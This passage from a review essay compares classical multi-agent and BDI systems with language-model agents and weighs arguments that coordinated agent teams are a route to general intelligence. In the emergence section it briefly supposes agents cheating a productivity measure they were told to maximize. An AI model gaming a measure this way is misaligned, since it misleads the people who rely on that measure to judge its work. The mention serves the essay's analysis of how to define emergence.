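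La Malfa and colleagues accept that language-model agents are reactive and proactive, but argue that a social agent must also be able to work out other agents' goals, negotiate with them and enlist their help. Most language models learn to respond to a user's requests, and a prompt then assigns them a role in a team. Any cooperation comes from the orchestrator or a fixed workflow. Some supposed teams do little more than take a majority vote among several answers, which requires no interaction. La Malfa and colleagues also cite tests in which models misjudged what others believed or intended, and evidence that teams often fail because they coordinate poorly.

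The tests they cite are mostly from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. The objection to scripted roles is more durable, although it would also apply to much classical work. A user had to give Smith's nodes the procedures for ranking and bidding on each type of task, but node 42 did decide whether to take the job and for whom. Some newer teams also rely less on scripts. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, contrast early systems such as ChatDev, where developers wrote roles such as "programmer" into the prompts, with ADAS, in which one agent creates and evaluates new roles.

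La Malfa and colleagues' second criticism is that people who design environments today assume every agent is a language model that communicates in text. Classical designers tried to assume little about the agents, so that different kinds could share an environment. To check their criticism, La Malfa and colleagues classified the environments in about 110 influential papers on benchmarks and evaluations, published between 2023 and April 2025. They recorded how much an agent could observe, how predictable events were, whether each state depended on earlier ones, whether change was continuous or came in steps, and how freely agents could alter things. Most environments gave each agent a partial view of a predictable world that changed in steps, and the vast majority represented that world as text. This is good evidence about how researchers test agent teams, but it doesn't show how companies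 use them.

They also argue that an environment containing language models can never be fully deterministic, because a model may respond differently to the same input even with random sampling turned off. This seems to confuse the environment with the agents in it. Chess, for example, is deterministic even when the players are erratic. The practical concern is still reasonable, since a safety rule that triggers every time is of limited use if nobody can guarantee how the agents will respond to it. Free text can also cause problems. In CAMEL, an early system in which two language models worked on a task together, the models sometimes swapped roles or got stuck in endless exchanges.

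Their third area is coordination and communication. Classical agents ordinarily run asynchronously, which means they work at the same time and each at its own pace. If one sends new data before another has finished with the last batch, the receiver can store the data or tell the sender to wait. Language-model agents more often take turns in a fixed sequence, or work in parallel without interacting. La Malfa and colleagues searched the literature from 2022 to 2025 and found only 22 works that explicitly modelled or discussed asynchronous interaction. For comparison, they mention a reading list of more than 1,400 articles on agent teams, though 22 in 1,400 is not a measured rate. AutoGen, a Microsoft toolkit, supports asynchronous work, but developers must define it separately for each action and event, which makes mistakes likely.

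La Malfa and colleagues also think ordinary language is an inefficient and ambiguous way for agents to communicate. For example, "A car is coming" might be a remark or a warning. They would use structured messages for routine exchanges and ordinary language mainly for first contact and errors. Defenders of ordinary language can point to methods that reduce token use, one of them by 28 to 73 percent. La Malfa and colleagues reply that this method needs a computationally intensive search for the best pattern of communication, and that the result doesn't transfer to other tasks. They welcome A2A as a step towards common standards, so they are partly asking for work that has since begun.

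The last area is emergence, meaning behaviour that a group shows but its members do not show alone. La Malfa and colleagues examined more than 60 papers from 2023 to 2025 that mentioned emergent behaviour in agent teams. Only a few defined a clear measure of it. Most described whatever the researchers found most striking, as in a study that left agents to build a society in the video game Minecraft. Language models are trained on many descriptions of how people form societies, so a single model might produce such behaviour without any contribution from the group. To tell the difference, researchers need a definition that an experiment could prove wrong. La Malfa and colleagues suggest asking whether the behaviour follows from the goals the agents already have. For example, cheating a productivity measure follows from being told to maximize productivity, whereas developing a different goal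 altogether would be another kind of emergence.

Biologists learned a lot from watching flocks of birds before they had precise measures, but watching language-model agents is less informative because the models may have been trained on descriptions of the behavior being studied. Better experiments are possible. *Contemporary Agent Technology* reports on a study in which language-model agents played a naming game and settled on shared names without central direction. The population developed a strong preference for some names even when individual agents had none, and a committed minority could overturn the convention once that minority reached a certain size. The researchers could compare the group with its members, which most of the papers in the survey failed to do.

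Since then, developers have begun to train some models alongside other agents. This addresses the criticism about social behaviour, though perhaps not fully, because La Malfa and colleagues want cooperation and competition to be part of a model's initial training and consider later fine-tuning insufficient on its own. They also acknowledge an opposing reply, that agents don't need social training if an orchestrator can coordinate the work well enough. Neither reply addresses the other three criticisms. A model with excellent social skills may still work in a text-only environment and act in a fixed sequence, and its developers may still have no measure of emergence.

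### Commitments, norms and the charge of renaming

Dignum and Dignum make a related complaint from within the same research tradition. They list ten concepts from classical multi-agent research and judge that six, including explicit beliefs and intentions, negotiation, norms and trust, are missing from agentic AI or rarely applied in it. They consider the other four, including communication protocols and joint planning, present only in a weak form. They admit that classical researchers are partly to blame for these gaps because they failed to make their work known.

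Explicit commitments matter more in a team than in a single agent because other agents rely on them. Suppose the traveller to Lisbon has one agent to book flights and another to book the hotel. If the only available return flight leaves a day late, the hotel agent has to add a night and the traveller has to approve the change. In a classical joint plan, the flight agent has a record that the hotel booking depends on the flight dates. Dignum and Dignum argue that language-model agents usually lack a shared model of such dependencies, so their cooperation is "opportunistic rather than structured". The flight agent may well mention the new date, but nothing in the design ensures that it will.

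Norms are the rules that members of a group expect one another to follow. Classical researchers wrote them in formal logic, for example as an obligation to pay a fee when entering a park, and could assign a monitoring agent to fine or exclude violators. Dignum and Dignum stress that a norm is more than a fixed restriction, because people sometimes have good reason to break one. Most people accept, for example, that someone will exceed the speed limit to get a partner in labour to hospital. An agent needs some understanding of both the rule and the values behind it to recognize such a case. Dignum and Dignum doubt that a model can learn this reliably from text, where violations are rare and varied.

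However, Dignum and Dignum's verdict that norms are "not modeled" is too strong. *Contemporary Agent Technology* treats an instruction to respect users' privacy as a social law written in ordinary language, and counts a model's safety training as a way of enforcing such laws in advance. These teams do have norms, but not in a form that another program can inspect and enforce. Researchers have also experimented with negotiation, which Dignum and Dignum mark as absent, in language-model agents. These agents tend to rely on persuasion, whereas classical agents calculated the value of each offer.

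These criticisms are hard to reconcile with Botti's claim that agentic AI is a rebranding, although Botti, La Malfa and colleagues, and the Dignums all want developers to read the older literature. A team with no bids, no commitments and no messages with defined meanings is not simply a classical multi-agent system under another name. The two positions are compatible only if Botti is describing the concept of several agents dividing up work, and the others are describing how the agents do it.

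Majority voting among models differs from a contract net mainly by leaving out parts of the mechanism, which isn't a step forward in coordination. Wang and colleagues regard language-model teams and classical systems as complementary, with classical methods still necessary for reliable low-level control and mathematical guarantees. The main thing language-model teams add is that the models can do much of the work of deciding what messages should contain. Smith acknowledged that the contract net supplied only a framework, and that users still had the difficult job of specifying what should go in each part of a message for every new kind of problem.

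## The case that language models made agents a new kind of system

Classical designs, from STRIPS to the contract net, relied on people to describe each new kind of task in advance. The case that language models made agents a new kind of system depends on how agents built on these models act in situations nobody described.

### A strike closes the airport

Suppose the traveller who must reach Lisbon by 9 a.m. for under 400 euros faces a strike that closes Lisbon airport until noon. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) writes each entry in a plan library as *φ*[*α*]*ψ*, meaning that *α* is a reasonable plan for achieving *ψ* when the agent believes *φ*. For the travel company's "rebook" plan, *ψ* is a seat on a flight that reaches Lisbon in time, *α* is the series of booking steps, and *φ* is that a suitable flight has a free seat.

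The cancellation triggers the plan as before, but now no flight satisfies *φ*. The BDI agent looks for another plan that achieves the same *ψ*, finds none, and fails. A programmer who had anticipated strikes could have added a plan to fly to Porto and continue by road. The agent would then cope with this strike, but not with a storm that also blocked the road from Porto.

The language-model agent searches for flights and finds nothing that lands before noon. If the harness includes a web-search tool, the model can look for the reason and read about the strike. The model has learned from its training text that Porto has an airport a few hours from Lisbon by road, so it searches for flights there and finds one that lands at 9:30 p.m. and costs 210 euros. Another search turns up a night coach that reaches Lisbon at 5:30 a.m. for 25 euros. The agent asks the traveller whether a night coach is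 acceptable, books the flight, and sends a link for the coach, because it has no tool for buying coach tickets. The agent has a plan, although the design doesn't guarantee a good one, and the model might have paid for the flight before checking that the coach had seats.

The comparison is slightly unfair to BDI agents, because some of them can call a planner. *Real-Time BDI Agents* (2022) describes an agent that calls one when its library has no applicable plan, then stores the new plan for reuse. In the paper's simulator, the planner could do this only for main goals, and the paper leaves missing plans for sub-goals to future work. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) derives plans from a goal written as a logical formula and accounts for other agents that might help or interfere. Either method could find the route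 through Porto only if someone had formally described coach travel, and a company that sells flights has little reason to do that.

The language-model agent's route through Porto depends on changes in how the agent receives its goal, where it gets the material for its plans, and how widely one policy (the rule for picking its next action) applies.

A BDI agent's goal has to match the *ψ* of some stored plan, whereas a language-model agent works from the traveller's own message. That message can include a condition no programmer provided for, such as "I can't sleep on a coach". Schneider (2025), in *Generative to Agentic AI*, notes that current reasoning models need only a high-level goal and work out the detailed steps themselves. But Schneider also considers it harder to specify an agent for every eventuality than to write a prompt for a narrow task. For example, the agent may well book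 a coach if the traveller forgets to mention that condition.

The same policy can also do very different jobs. The model that finds the way through Porto could add a diagram to a README using the same weights, with different instructions and tools. The program that runs the BDI cycle could also be reused, for flights or for spacecraft maintenance, but each would need its own plan library, because a plan for rebooking a passenger doesn't help with a faulty valve.

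### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

The largest of these changes is where agents get the material for their plans, because the difficulty of acquiring knowledge held back artificial intelligence for decades. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) listed acquiring experts' knowledge, representing it and using it among the important problems in designing knowledge-based systems. These systems kept facts and if-then rules in a knowledge base, and a separate program reasoned over them. One of them, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* credits it with showing that a program could match or surpass human experts on a practical task.

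But people had to get every one of those rules from human experts, and the system failed on any question the rules didn't cover. Adding rules by hand was too slow to work on a large scale. Researchers call this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes it as the main obstacle to wider use of such systems. BDI agents have the same problem with plans. Machine learning has eased part of it. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* cites work on learning the conditions (*φ*) under which an agent should select a plan, though this work does not supply the body of the plan (*α*).

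A language model avoids the bottleneck because its training text already contains much of what experts and other people know, written down for other purposes, so developers don't have to interview them. But developers cannot easily inspect or correct what the model has learned. A knowledge base has a "tell" operation that adds a fact permanently, and its developers can trace each conclusion back to the rules behind it. A language model has no real equivalent. It can use a fact that appears in its prompt, but only for that session, and retraining it is expensive and may change other things about the model.

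If the coach company stops its night service, a BDI programmer can delete one line, but the developer of a language-model agent has to put the correction in the prompt or rely on the agent to search for it. Schneider reports that even agents that learn from experience mostly do so by revising their own instructions and written skills, because continuously changing a model's weights is unstable. These agents therefore keep a small written knowledge base in addition to the large one the model has learned.

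### Planning moves from the harness into the weights

Early language-model agents left much of the planning to the harness, which is whatever the developer puts around the model, such as a prompt, a fixed workflow or an outside planner. In *Beyond Pipelines*, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) call this the pipeline approach and write the agent's action as *a* = *f*(*π*), where *π* is the model's own policy and *f* is the harness. In what they call a model-native agent, the agent's policy is just *π*, because training has taught the model to do what *f* did.

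Sang and colleagues illustrate the difference with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the developer puts a few worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, the reasoning steps and the answer. The model continues in the same pattern, and its weights don't change. They consider this brittle because ordinary text contains plenty of questions and answers but seldom all the steps between them. The model is therefore copying an unfamiliar pattern, and may stop following it when a new question differs much from the examples.

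Training a model on complete records of the steps requires somebody to write out a whole research project or disrupted journey, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the outcome. The model makes many attempts at a task, and each attempt *τ*, with all its steps, earns a reward *R*(*τ*). Training adjusts the weights to maximize E[*R*(*τ*)], the average reward over the model's own attempts.

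For the Lisbon agent, a developer might simulate thousands of disrupted journeys and give a reward only when the traveller arrives on time and within the budget. If the agent pays for the Porto flight before checking the coach, the traveller will sometimes be stranded, so attempts in which it checks first get a higher average reward. Training therefore makes checking more likely, although nobody has written a rule requiring it. One algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization, scores each attempt against others at the same task, so it doesn't need a second large network to estimate how good an attempt ought to be.

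Sang and colleagues trace the change through particular models. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason and plan in this way, and OpenAI's o3 also learned when to use tools. Research agents went through the same change. Google's early Deep Research agent used an engineered pipeline to manage its repeated searches and write the final report. OpenAI's version, fine-tuned from o3, learned to direct the whole process.

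It is an exaggeration to call the agent's policy identical to the model's. In Codex, for example, the harness still runs the commands and shortens the history when it grows too long. Sang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes on the open web may reinforce false leads that happened to end in a good result, and that it is hard to define a reward for qualities such as insight in a research report. Tests are still needed to show whether the learned behaviour amounts to planning and how much of an agent's success it explains.

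Even so, this kind of training weakens the comparison with older designs. Botti could liken a planner and its executors to hierarchical task planning because the harness had separate components for planning and execution. When a trained model divides the journey into steps on its own, no component corresponds to the methods that programmers wrote for a hierarchical planner.

### Sapkota and colleagues' paradigm shift

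Sapkota and colleagues see teams of agents as the break with earlier systems. They describe agentic AI as a paradigm shift marked by collaboration among agents, dynamic task decomposition, persistent memory and coordinated autonomy. They contrast it with a single AI agent using the example of a smart home. The single agent is a thermostat that learns its owner's schedule. In the agentic version, a forecasting agent warns of a heatwave, and an energy agent uses solar power to cool the house before electricity reaches its peak price. Other agents manage security and the household's schedule.

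A designer using classical agent techniques could have built most of this house. The contract net already divided up tasks, Hearsay-II's programs communicated through a shared blackboard, and Soar had an episodic memory. Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge such forerunners, and their history of the field mentions auctions that allocated resources in supply chains and BDI agents in simulations of air traffic control. The features on their list are therefore poor evidence of a new paradigm.

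The same history contains a better argument. Sapkota and colleagues write that earlier agents lacked self-learning, generative reasoning, and the ability to adapt to unstructured or changing environments. The claim about learning is too broad, since Soar could add rules to its own memory, but the claim about generative reasoning is stronger. Suppose the household buys an electric car. The designer of a classical system would have to add the car to the shared ontology and write rules for when it may charge. An orchestrator that runs on a language model can read the car's manual and work out a charging schedule without new code for that type of device, though the schedule may be bad. Dividing up the work is an old idea, but here the model does it instead of a programmer.

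If that is the better argument, the break would fall between BDI agents and language-model agents, whether these work alone or in teams. Sapkota and colleagues would then have put it too late, because they treat single language-model agents as the stage before the shift. A single agent also reasons generatively, as the one faced with the Lisbon strike did.

Other writers use the phrase "paradigm shift" for different comparisons. Schneider mainly compares agentic AI with early generative AI, such as the first version of ChatGPT, so that argument has little bearing on classical agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes a paradigm shift from symbolic AI to systems that learn implicit knowledge but, like Botti, presents "agentic" and "multi-agentic" AI as new names for a long-established field.

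### MuZero, AlphaStar, Cicero and Gato

This argument is easier to make by comparing language-model agents with planners and BDI agents, which used knowledge that people wrote down, than by comparing them with earlier agents that learned their behaviour.

MuZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, planned ahead in games without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three functions it learned. The first turned the board or screen into an internal state. The second predicted the next state and any reward from that state and a possible move. The third estimated which moves were promising and how the game would turn out. MuZero used these functions to run 800 simulations for each move in a board game and 50 in an Atari video game. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that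 was given the rules, in chess and shogi, and slightly outperformed it in Go. It achieved the best average score until then across 57 Atari games.

MuZero still played Atari well when Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search to a single simulation. They concluded that the network had internalized the benefits of search, so planning had already begun to move into the weights before the language-model era. But MuZero's knowledge was narrow. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Generalist Agent* that the best reinforcement-learning methods for board games used different weights for each game, so a network trained on Go was no use for chess. MuZero's designers also did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

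DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game with hidden information in which players run an economy and command hundreds of units. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate that players have about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and must plan over thousands of decisions. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games. It then trained for 44 days in a league against almost 900 versions of itself and its rivals, including "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. It reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8 percent of ranked human players.

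AlphaStar coordinated its own units very well, but in these matches it had no allies to persuade. It needed to train on human games because random exploration would almost never find a strategy that required thousands of correct steps in a row. The league had a separate main agent for each of the game's three races, and the network could issue only StarCraft commands.

Meta's Cicero had to deal with allies in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, with nothing binding them to their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes a planner that predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, then chose a move for Cicero and one for its partner. A language model turned this pair of moves, called an intent, into a message, and filters removed messages that were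 nonsensical or unwise. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than once.

The planner clearly affected what Cicero wrote. Experts judged 93 percent of its unfiltered messages consistent with its planned moves, compared with 83 percent for a version that saw the board but received no intents. Cicero modelled other players' aims and negotiated for their help, so it had much of the social ability that La Malfa and colleagues find missing from today's agent teams. But its language model had trained on messages from about 40,000 games of Diplomacy and did not choose the moves. An intent could contain only Diplomacy moves, so Cicero could not plan anything outside the game.

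Gato, which Reed and colleagues built at DeepMind, came closest to one policy for everything. It used the same network, with 1.2 billion parameters, for 604 tasks. Most were playing games or controlling real and simulated robots, but they also included captioning images and chatting. The software turned text, pieces of images, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into tokens, and Gato predicted the next tokens much as a language model does. On more than 450 of the tasks, it reached at least half of an expert's score. The experts were mostly specialized reinforcement-learning agents whose behaviour Gato had learned to copy.

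Reed and colleagues also tested whether this breadth helped with new tasks by withholding all data for four of them. Ideally Gato would have learned each task from a demonstration in its prompt, but the demonstrations were too long for its context window of 1,024 tokens, so the researchers fine-tuned a smaller version on a limited number of demonstrations instead. Earlier training on all the other data gave the best results on two tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and doing a simulated assembly job. On the third, collecting apples in a simulated 3D world, earlier training on similar tasks was enough. On the fourth, the Atari game *Boxing*, a network with no earlier training did better than any pretrained network.

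Earlier training on text and images alone gave no benefit on the pole task and made the assembly results worse. It helped on the apple task, perhaps because the scenes looked natural enough for the network to apply what it had learned from photographs. In conversation, Gato's replies were usually relevant but often superficial or wrong.

### Is breadth a difference of kind?

The precedents show that no single part of the argument was entirely new. MuZero had absorbed planning into its weights, Cicero used ordinary language in pursuit of a plan, and Gato had one policy for hundreds of tasks. But none of them could take on an unfamiliar kind of job from a written description without changes to its weights.

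Sang and colleagues point to two differences between language-model agents and classical reinforcement-learning agents. A classical agent started with random behaviour and spent much of its training on worthless attempts, while a language model starts with enough knowledge to make sensible ones. The classical agent also had a fixed set of situations, actions and rewards. A language model can receive almost any situation and write almost any action as text, and developers can define success flexibly, for example by whether a program passes its tests. To rebook flights, MuZero would need a new set of actions, a reward and an enormous number of practice trips, while a language-model agent needs a short description of the booking tool.

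One can still reasonably argue that the difference is only one of degree. Reed and colleagues blamed limited memory for Gato's inability to learn from demonstrations in its prompt, and they expected larger models and more data to make such agents more general. On this view, today's agents are more advanced versions of the same kind of system. Developers also still train models for particular kinds of work, such as research or operating a computer through its screen, and an agent that needs extra training for each important kind of work is not so different from Gato.

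Agent designs differ in what they need to handle a task outside their repertoire. A BDI agent needs new plans or a formal description, MuZero needed a new round of training, and Gato needed demonstrations and fine-tuning. A language-model agent often needs only a paragraph from its user. This looks like a difference in how the agent works, and not only in how much it can do. The distinction matters because there is no number of tasks at which a broad agent becomes a new kind of agent. Arthur's test leaves open whether the means of choosing an action counts as an agent's base principle. If it does, then choosing with a network trained on general text is a new principle for agents.

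The case for a new mechanism is therefore strong in comparison with planners and BDI agents, but narrower in comparison with agents that had already learned to plan. It is strongest for tasks that people have written a lot about. The Lisbon trip suits a language model because the model's training text covers airports, coaches and strikes extensively. Gato's results on the pole and assembly tasks suggest that text helps much less when success depends on skilled movement.

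## The case that coordinated agents are a separate route to general intelligence

Language models may have given agents a new mechanism without giving them a separate route to general intelligence. Researchers who believe in such a route usually have teams of agents in mind. The idea that intelligence comes from many limited parts working together is decades older than language models.

### Minsky's society of mind

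Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, set out this idea in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. In the prologue, he calls the parts of a mind "agents" and says each does something so simple that it needs no thought. In his view, true intelligence appears only when these agents join in societies "in certain very special ways".

*Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory to a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built at MIT in the late 1960s. The robot looked at a structure of children's blocks through cameras and built a copy with a mechanical hand. This took hundreds of small programs, such as Move, See and Grasp, and no single method worked well alone. For example, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone, so it also had to use knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. Minsky concluded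 that only a society of different processes would be enough. The conventional view at the time was closer to that of Allen Newell, later a co-designer of Soar, who had written in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net".

Minsky's agents differ greatly from the members of a modern agent team. Each is about as complex as a subroutine, and most are too simple to interpret one another's languages, so they work mainly by switching one another on and off. A "K-line" reactivates the agents that were active when the mind solved an earlier problem. Singh warns against thinking of them as a human community, because people are general-purpose and these agents are specialized. A language model that can both rebook a flight and edit a README is more like a person in this respect.

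Minsky therefore anticipated the concept, but his theory is weak evidence that several broad models together will be more general than one of them. A single large network whose parts do different jobs might fit the theory just as well. The theory is also largely untested. Singh found in 2003 that researchers had rarely tried to implement it, whereas Soar had gone through a series of versions.

### Intelligence as social organisation

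In the *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, make a historical argument for the same route and reject the common picture of a single enormous mind that keeps improving itself. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation and did not require individual brains to improve. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate work over longer periods than any member could. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy, so the system was in practice more intelligent than the scribe.

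Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from mixed societies of people and agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, divide the work among the copies, and combine the results, and any copy that got stuck could do the same. They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom, for example, works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. They also point out that social scientists have spent a century studying how a group's size, hierarchy and division of labour affect its performance, but AI developers have used almost none of this research.

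The historical pattern is a weaker guide to AI than it looks. People could not enlarge their brains or copy one person's skills into another's head, so they could go much beyond what one person can do only by organising more people. Developers, however, can enlarge a model and train it on what millions of people have written. Evans and colleagues themselves describe a language model's parameters as a compressed record of human communication. If so, one network can absorb a good deal of what societies have learned without being organised as a society.

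Evans and Agüera y Arcas reply that a reasoning model already contains a society, because its written reasoning resembles a debate. If so, the social theory would be true of single models too, but most of the contrast between one mind and many would disappear. Their evidence comes from an earlier study they wrote with three other researchers.

### The societies-of-thought study

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the text that reasoning models write before they answer, called a reasoning trace. They gave six models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. Two were reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The other four were ordinary chat models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, including a close relative of each reasoning model. Another language model counted four conversational behaviours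 in each trace: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

The reasoning models' traces were much more conversational than those of related models. The share containing questions and answers was 34 percentage points higher for R1 than for V3, and 46 points higher for QwQ than for its relative. Kim and colleagues compared the models on the same problems and adjusted for trace length, so longer traces alone don't explain the gap. R1 also used these conversational behaviours more on harder problems. On one chemistry problem, it corrected its identification of a compound and considered other possible reactions, while V3 did neither and settled on a wrong answer, which it called "a reasonable estimate".

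The judging model also divided each trace into distinct voices. To test this ability, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned words to the right speaker 82 percent of the time when there were two speakers and 69 percent when there were four. This result is good evidence that the judging model can recognise the style of a conversation, but it can't show that a model's trace has several speakers in any deeper sense.

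These comparisons show only that conversation and accuracy go together, so Kim and colleagues also altered a model's internal activity. They took a small model trained on R1's outputs and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into thousands of patterns called features. They chose one feature that was active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations, and strengthened or weakened it while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles. In these puzzles, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

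Strengthening the surprise feature doubled accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent and made all four conversational behaviours more common. Reversing it reduced accuracy to 23.8 percent. Most of this effect seems specific to that feature, because strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind. The surprise feature also made the model check its results against the target far more often, which a person working alone would do too. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an independent commentary, points out that the experiment cannot rule out that an unknown internal process causes both the dialogue and the better reasoning.

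Training experiments give stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues trained a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 percent over 250 steps. Questions and conflicts between perspectives also became more common, even without a reward for them. Reconciliation hardly increased, so the perspectives competed more than they combined.

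Before this training, they also gave some copies of the model examples to imitate, either dialogues or monologues solving the same problems. After 40 steps, models given dialogues solved about 38 percent of the puzzles, compared with 28 percent for those given monologues. The gap was larger in Llama-3.2-3B, at 40 against 18 percent after 150 steps. But according to the commentary, the two Qwen versions ended at almost the same accuracy, so dialogue mainly made that model learn faster. Training on Countdown dialogues also helped a model learn to spot false political headlines, although Kim and colleagues compared it with a model given no such examples, not with one trained on monologues.

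Evans and colleagues overstated the evidence when they wrote in *Science* that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage on hard tasks. According to the commentary, social behaviours account for only about 20 percent of the advantage in the study's own statistical analysis, and the interventions were on much smaller models than R1. Kim and colleagues are more cautious, and decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. A model may simply have learned that certain phrases are useful.

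Every trace in the study came from a single network, so the results are some evidence against the view that general intelligence requires separate agents. They suggest that disagreement helps solve problems and that one model can learn to produce it without a team. Designers of agent teams might still learn from the results, for example that it helps to have members with different perspectives, but the study didn't test any teams.

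### General intelligence spread across many limited agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a more modest claim in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), about where general intelligence may first appear. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. They argue for a "patchwork AGI hypothesis", in which a network of agents might reach this level before any single agent does, just as a company can do things that none of its employees can do alone. Eric Drexler made a similar proposal in 2019, that very advanced abilities would come from many limited AI services working together.

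Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results. They conclude that the group can do something that none of its members can do alone. In this case, though, the members differ mainly in their tools, and a single agent with all of those tools could probably write the same report.

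Their economic argument is more convincing. Businesses often choose a cheaper model over a frontier one because it is good enough for most tasks. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialised models might still cost slightly less. Developers therefore have a reason to build many specialised models, along with programs that send each job to the right one. Common protocols such as MCP and A2A make these models easier to combine. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could build up gradually in such a network, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. People might fill some remaining gaps, such as physical work, but the result would then be AGI only in a weaker sense.

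This explains why companies might use many agents to save money, but it does not show that a network can reach abilities no single model could have. Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising a network as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solves a wide enough range of tasks that none of its members can solve alone. But a network of weak agents could meet this standard even if one stronger model outside the network could do all the same tasks, so meeting it would not make the network a separate route to general intelligence.

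The hypothesis also depends on single agents having gaps for others to fill. Tomašev and colleagues cited evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. That limit is out of date, since by December 2026 the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models can still be uneven in other ways, but each gap that closes leaves less for a patchwork to add. Tomašev and colleagues also count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But copies tend to share weaknesses, so any complementary skills would have to come from different tools, instructions or further training.

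### Liao and colleagues' theorem

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) call agentic AI "a necessary paradigm" for general intelligence and try to prove mathematically that a team of specialists learns more efficiently than a single large model. They use "agentic AI" as Sapkota and colleagues do, to mean coordinated teams of agents, but one of their examples is Codex, which Bolin describes as one model in a loop.

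The proof treats each input as a point with *D* coordinates and assumes that the inputs for any one task lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, *d*. For example, a point on a mountain road has three coordinates, but the distance along the road is enough to locate it, so *D* is 3 and *d* is 1. The world contains *K* such tasks, each with its own surface and its own rule for the right answer.

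A single model has to use one set of parameters for every task. Liao and colleagues call the resulting compromise the "average trap". Suppose a model has one adjustable number, *θ*, and two equally common tasks. Its loss, or error, is ½*θ*² on one task and ½(*θ* − 2)² on the other. Two specialists would choose 0 and 2 and have no loss at all. The single model does best at *θ* = 1, with a loss of ½ on both tasks. For larger models, the penalty is approximately

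Σₖ (*α*ₖ/2) ‖*θ* − *θ*ₖ‖²,

where *α*ₖ is how common task *k* is, *θ*ₖ is the best setting for that task alone, and the distance counts for more in directions where the loss rises steeply. More data doesn't remove this penalty, because the model's best compromise is still a compromise.

The next step is to estimate how fast errors fall as a model sees more examples. If right answers change gradually from one input to the next, a model can estimate an unfamiliar answer from nearby examples. But halving the distance between examples takes twice as many examples on a line, four times as many on a flat surface and 2^*D* times as many in *D* dimensions. Liao and colleagues therefore give the single model an error of about *N*^(−1/*D*) after *N* examples. Each of the *K* specialists gets only *N*/*K* examples but has to cover only *d* dimensions. Their errors add up to *K*(*N*/*K*)^(−1/*d*).

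With 20 dimensions in all, 4 for each task, 10 tasks, and every unknown constant set to 1, the formulas give these errors:

| Training examples | One model | Ten specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.63 | 1.78 |
| 10⁶ | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 10⁸ | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The specialists start out worse because they have to divide up the data, but they overtake the single model at about 1.8 million examples. To get the error down to 0.1, they need a billion examples and the single model needs 10²⁰. The constants are arbitrary, so this calculation shows how the formulas behave and does not predict how any real system will perform.

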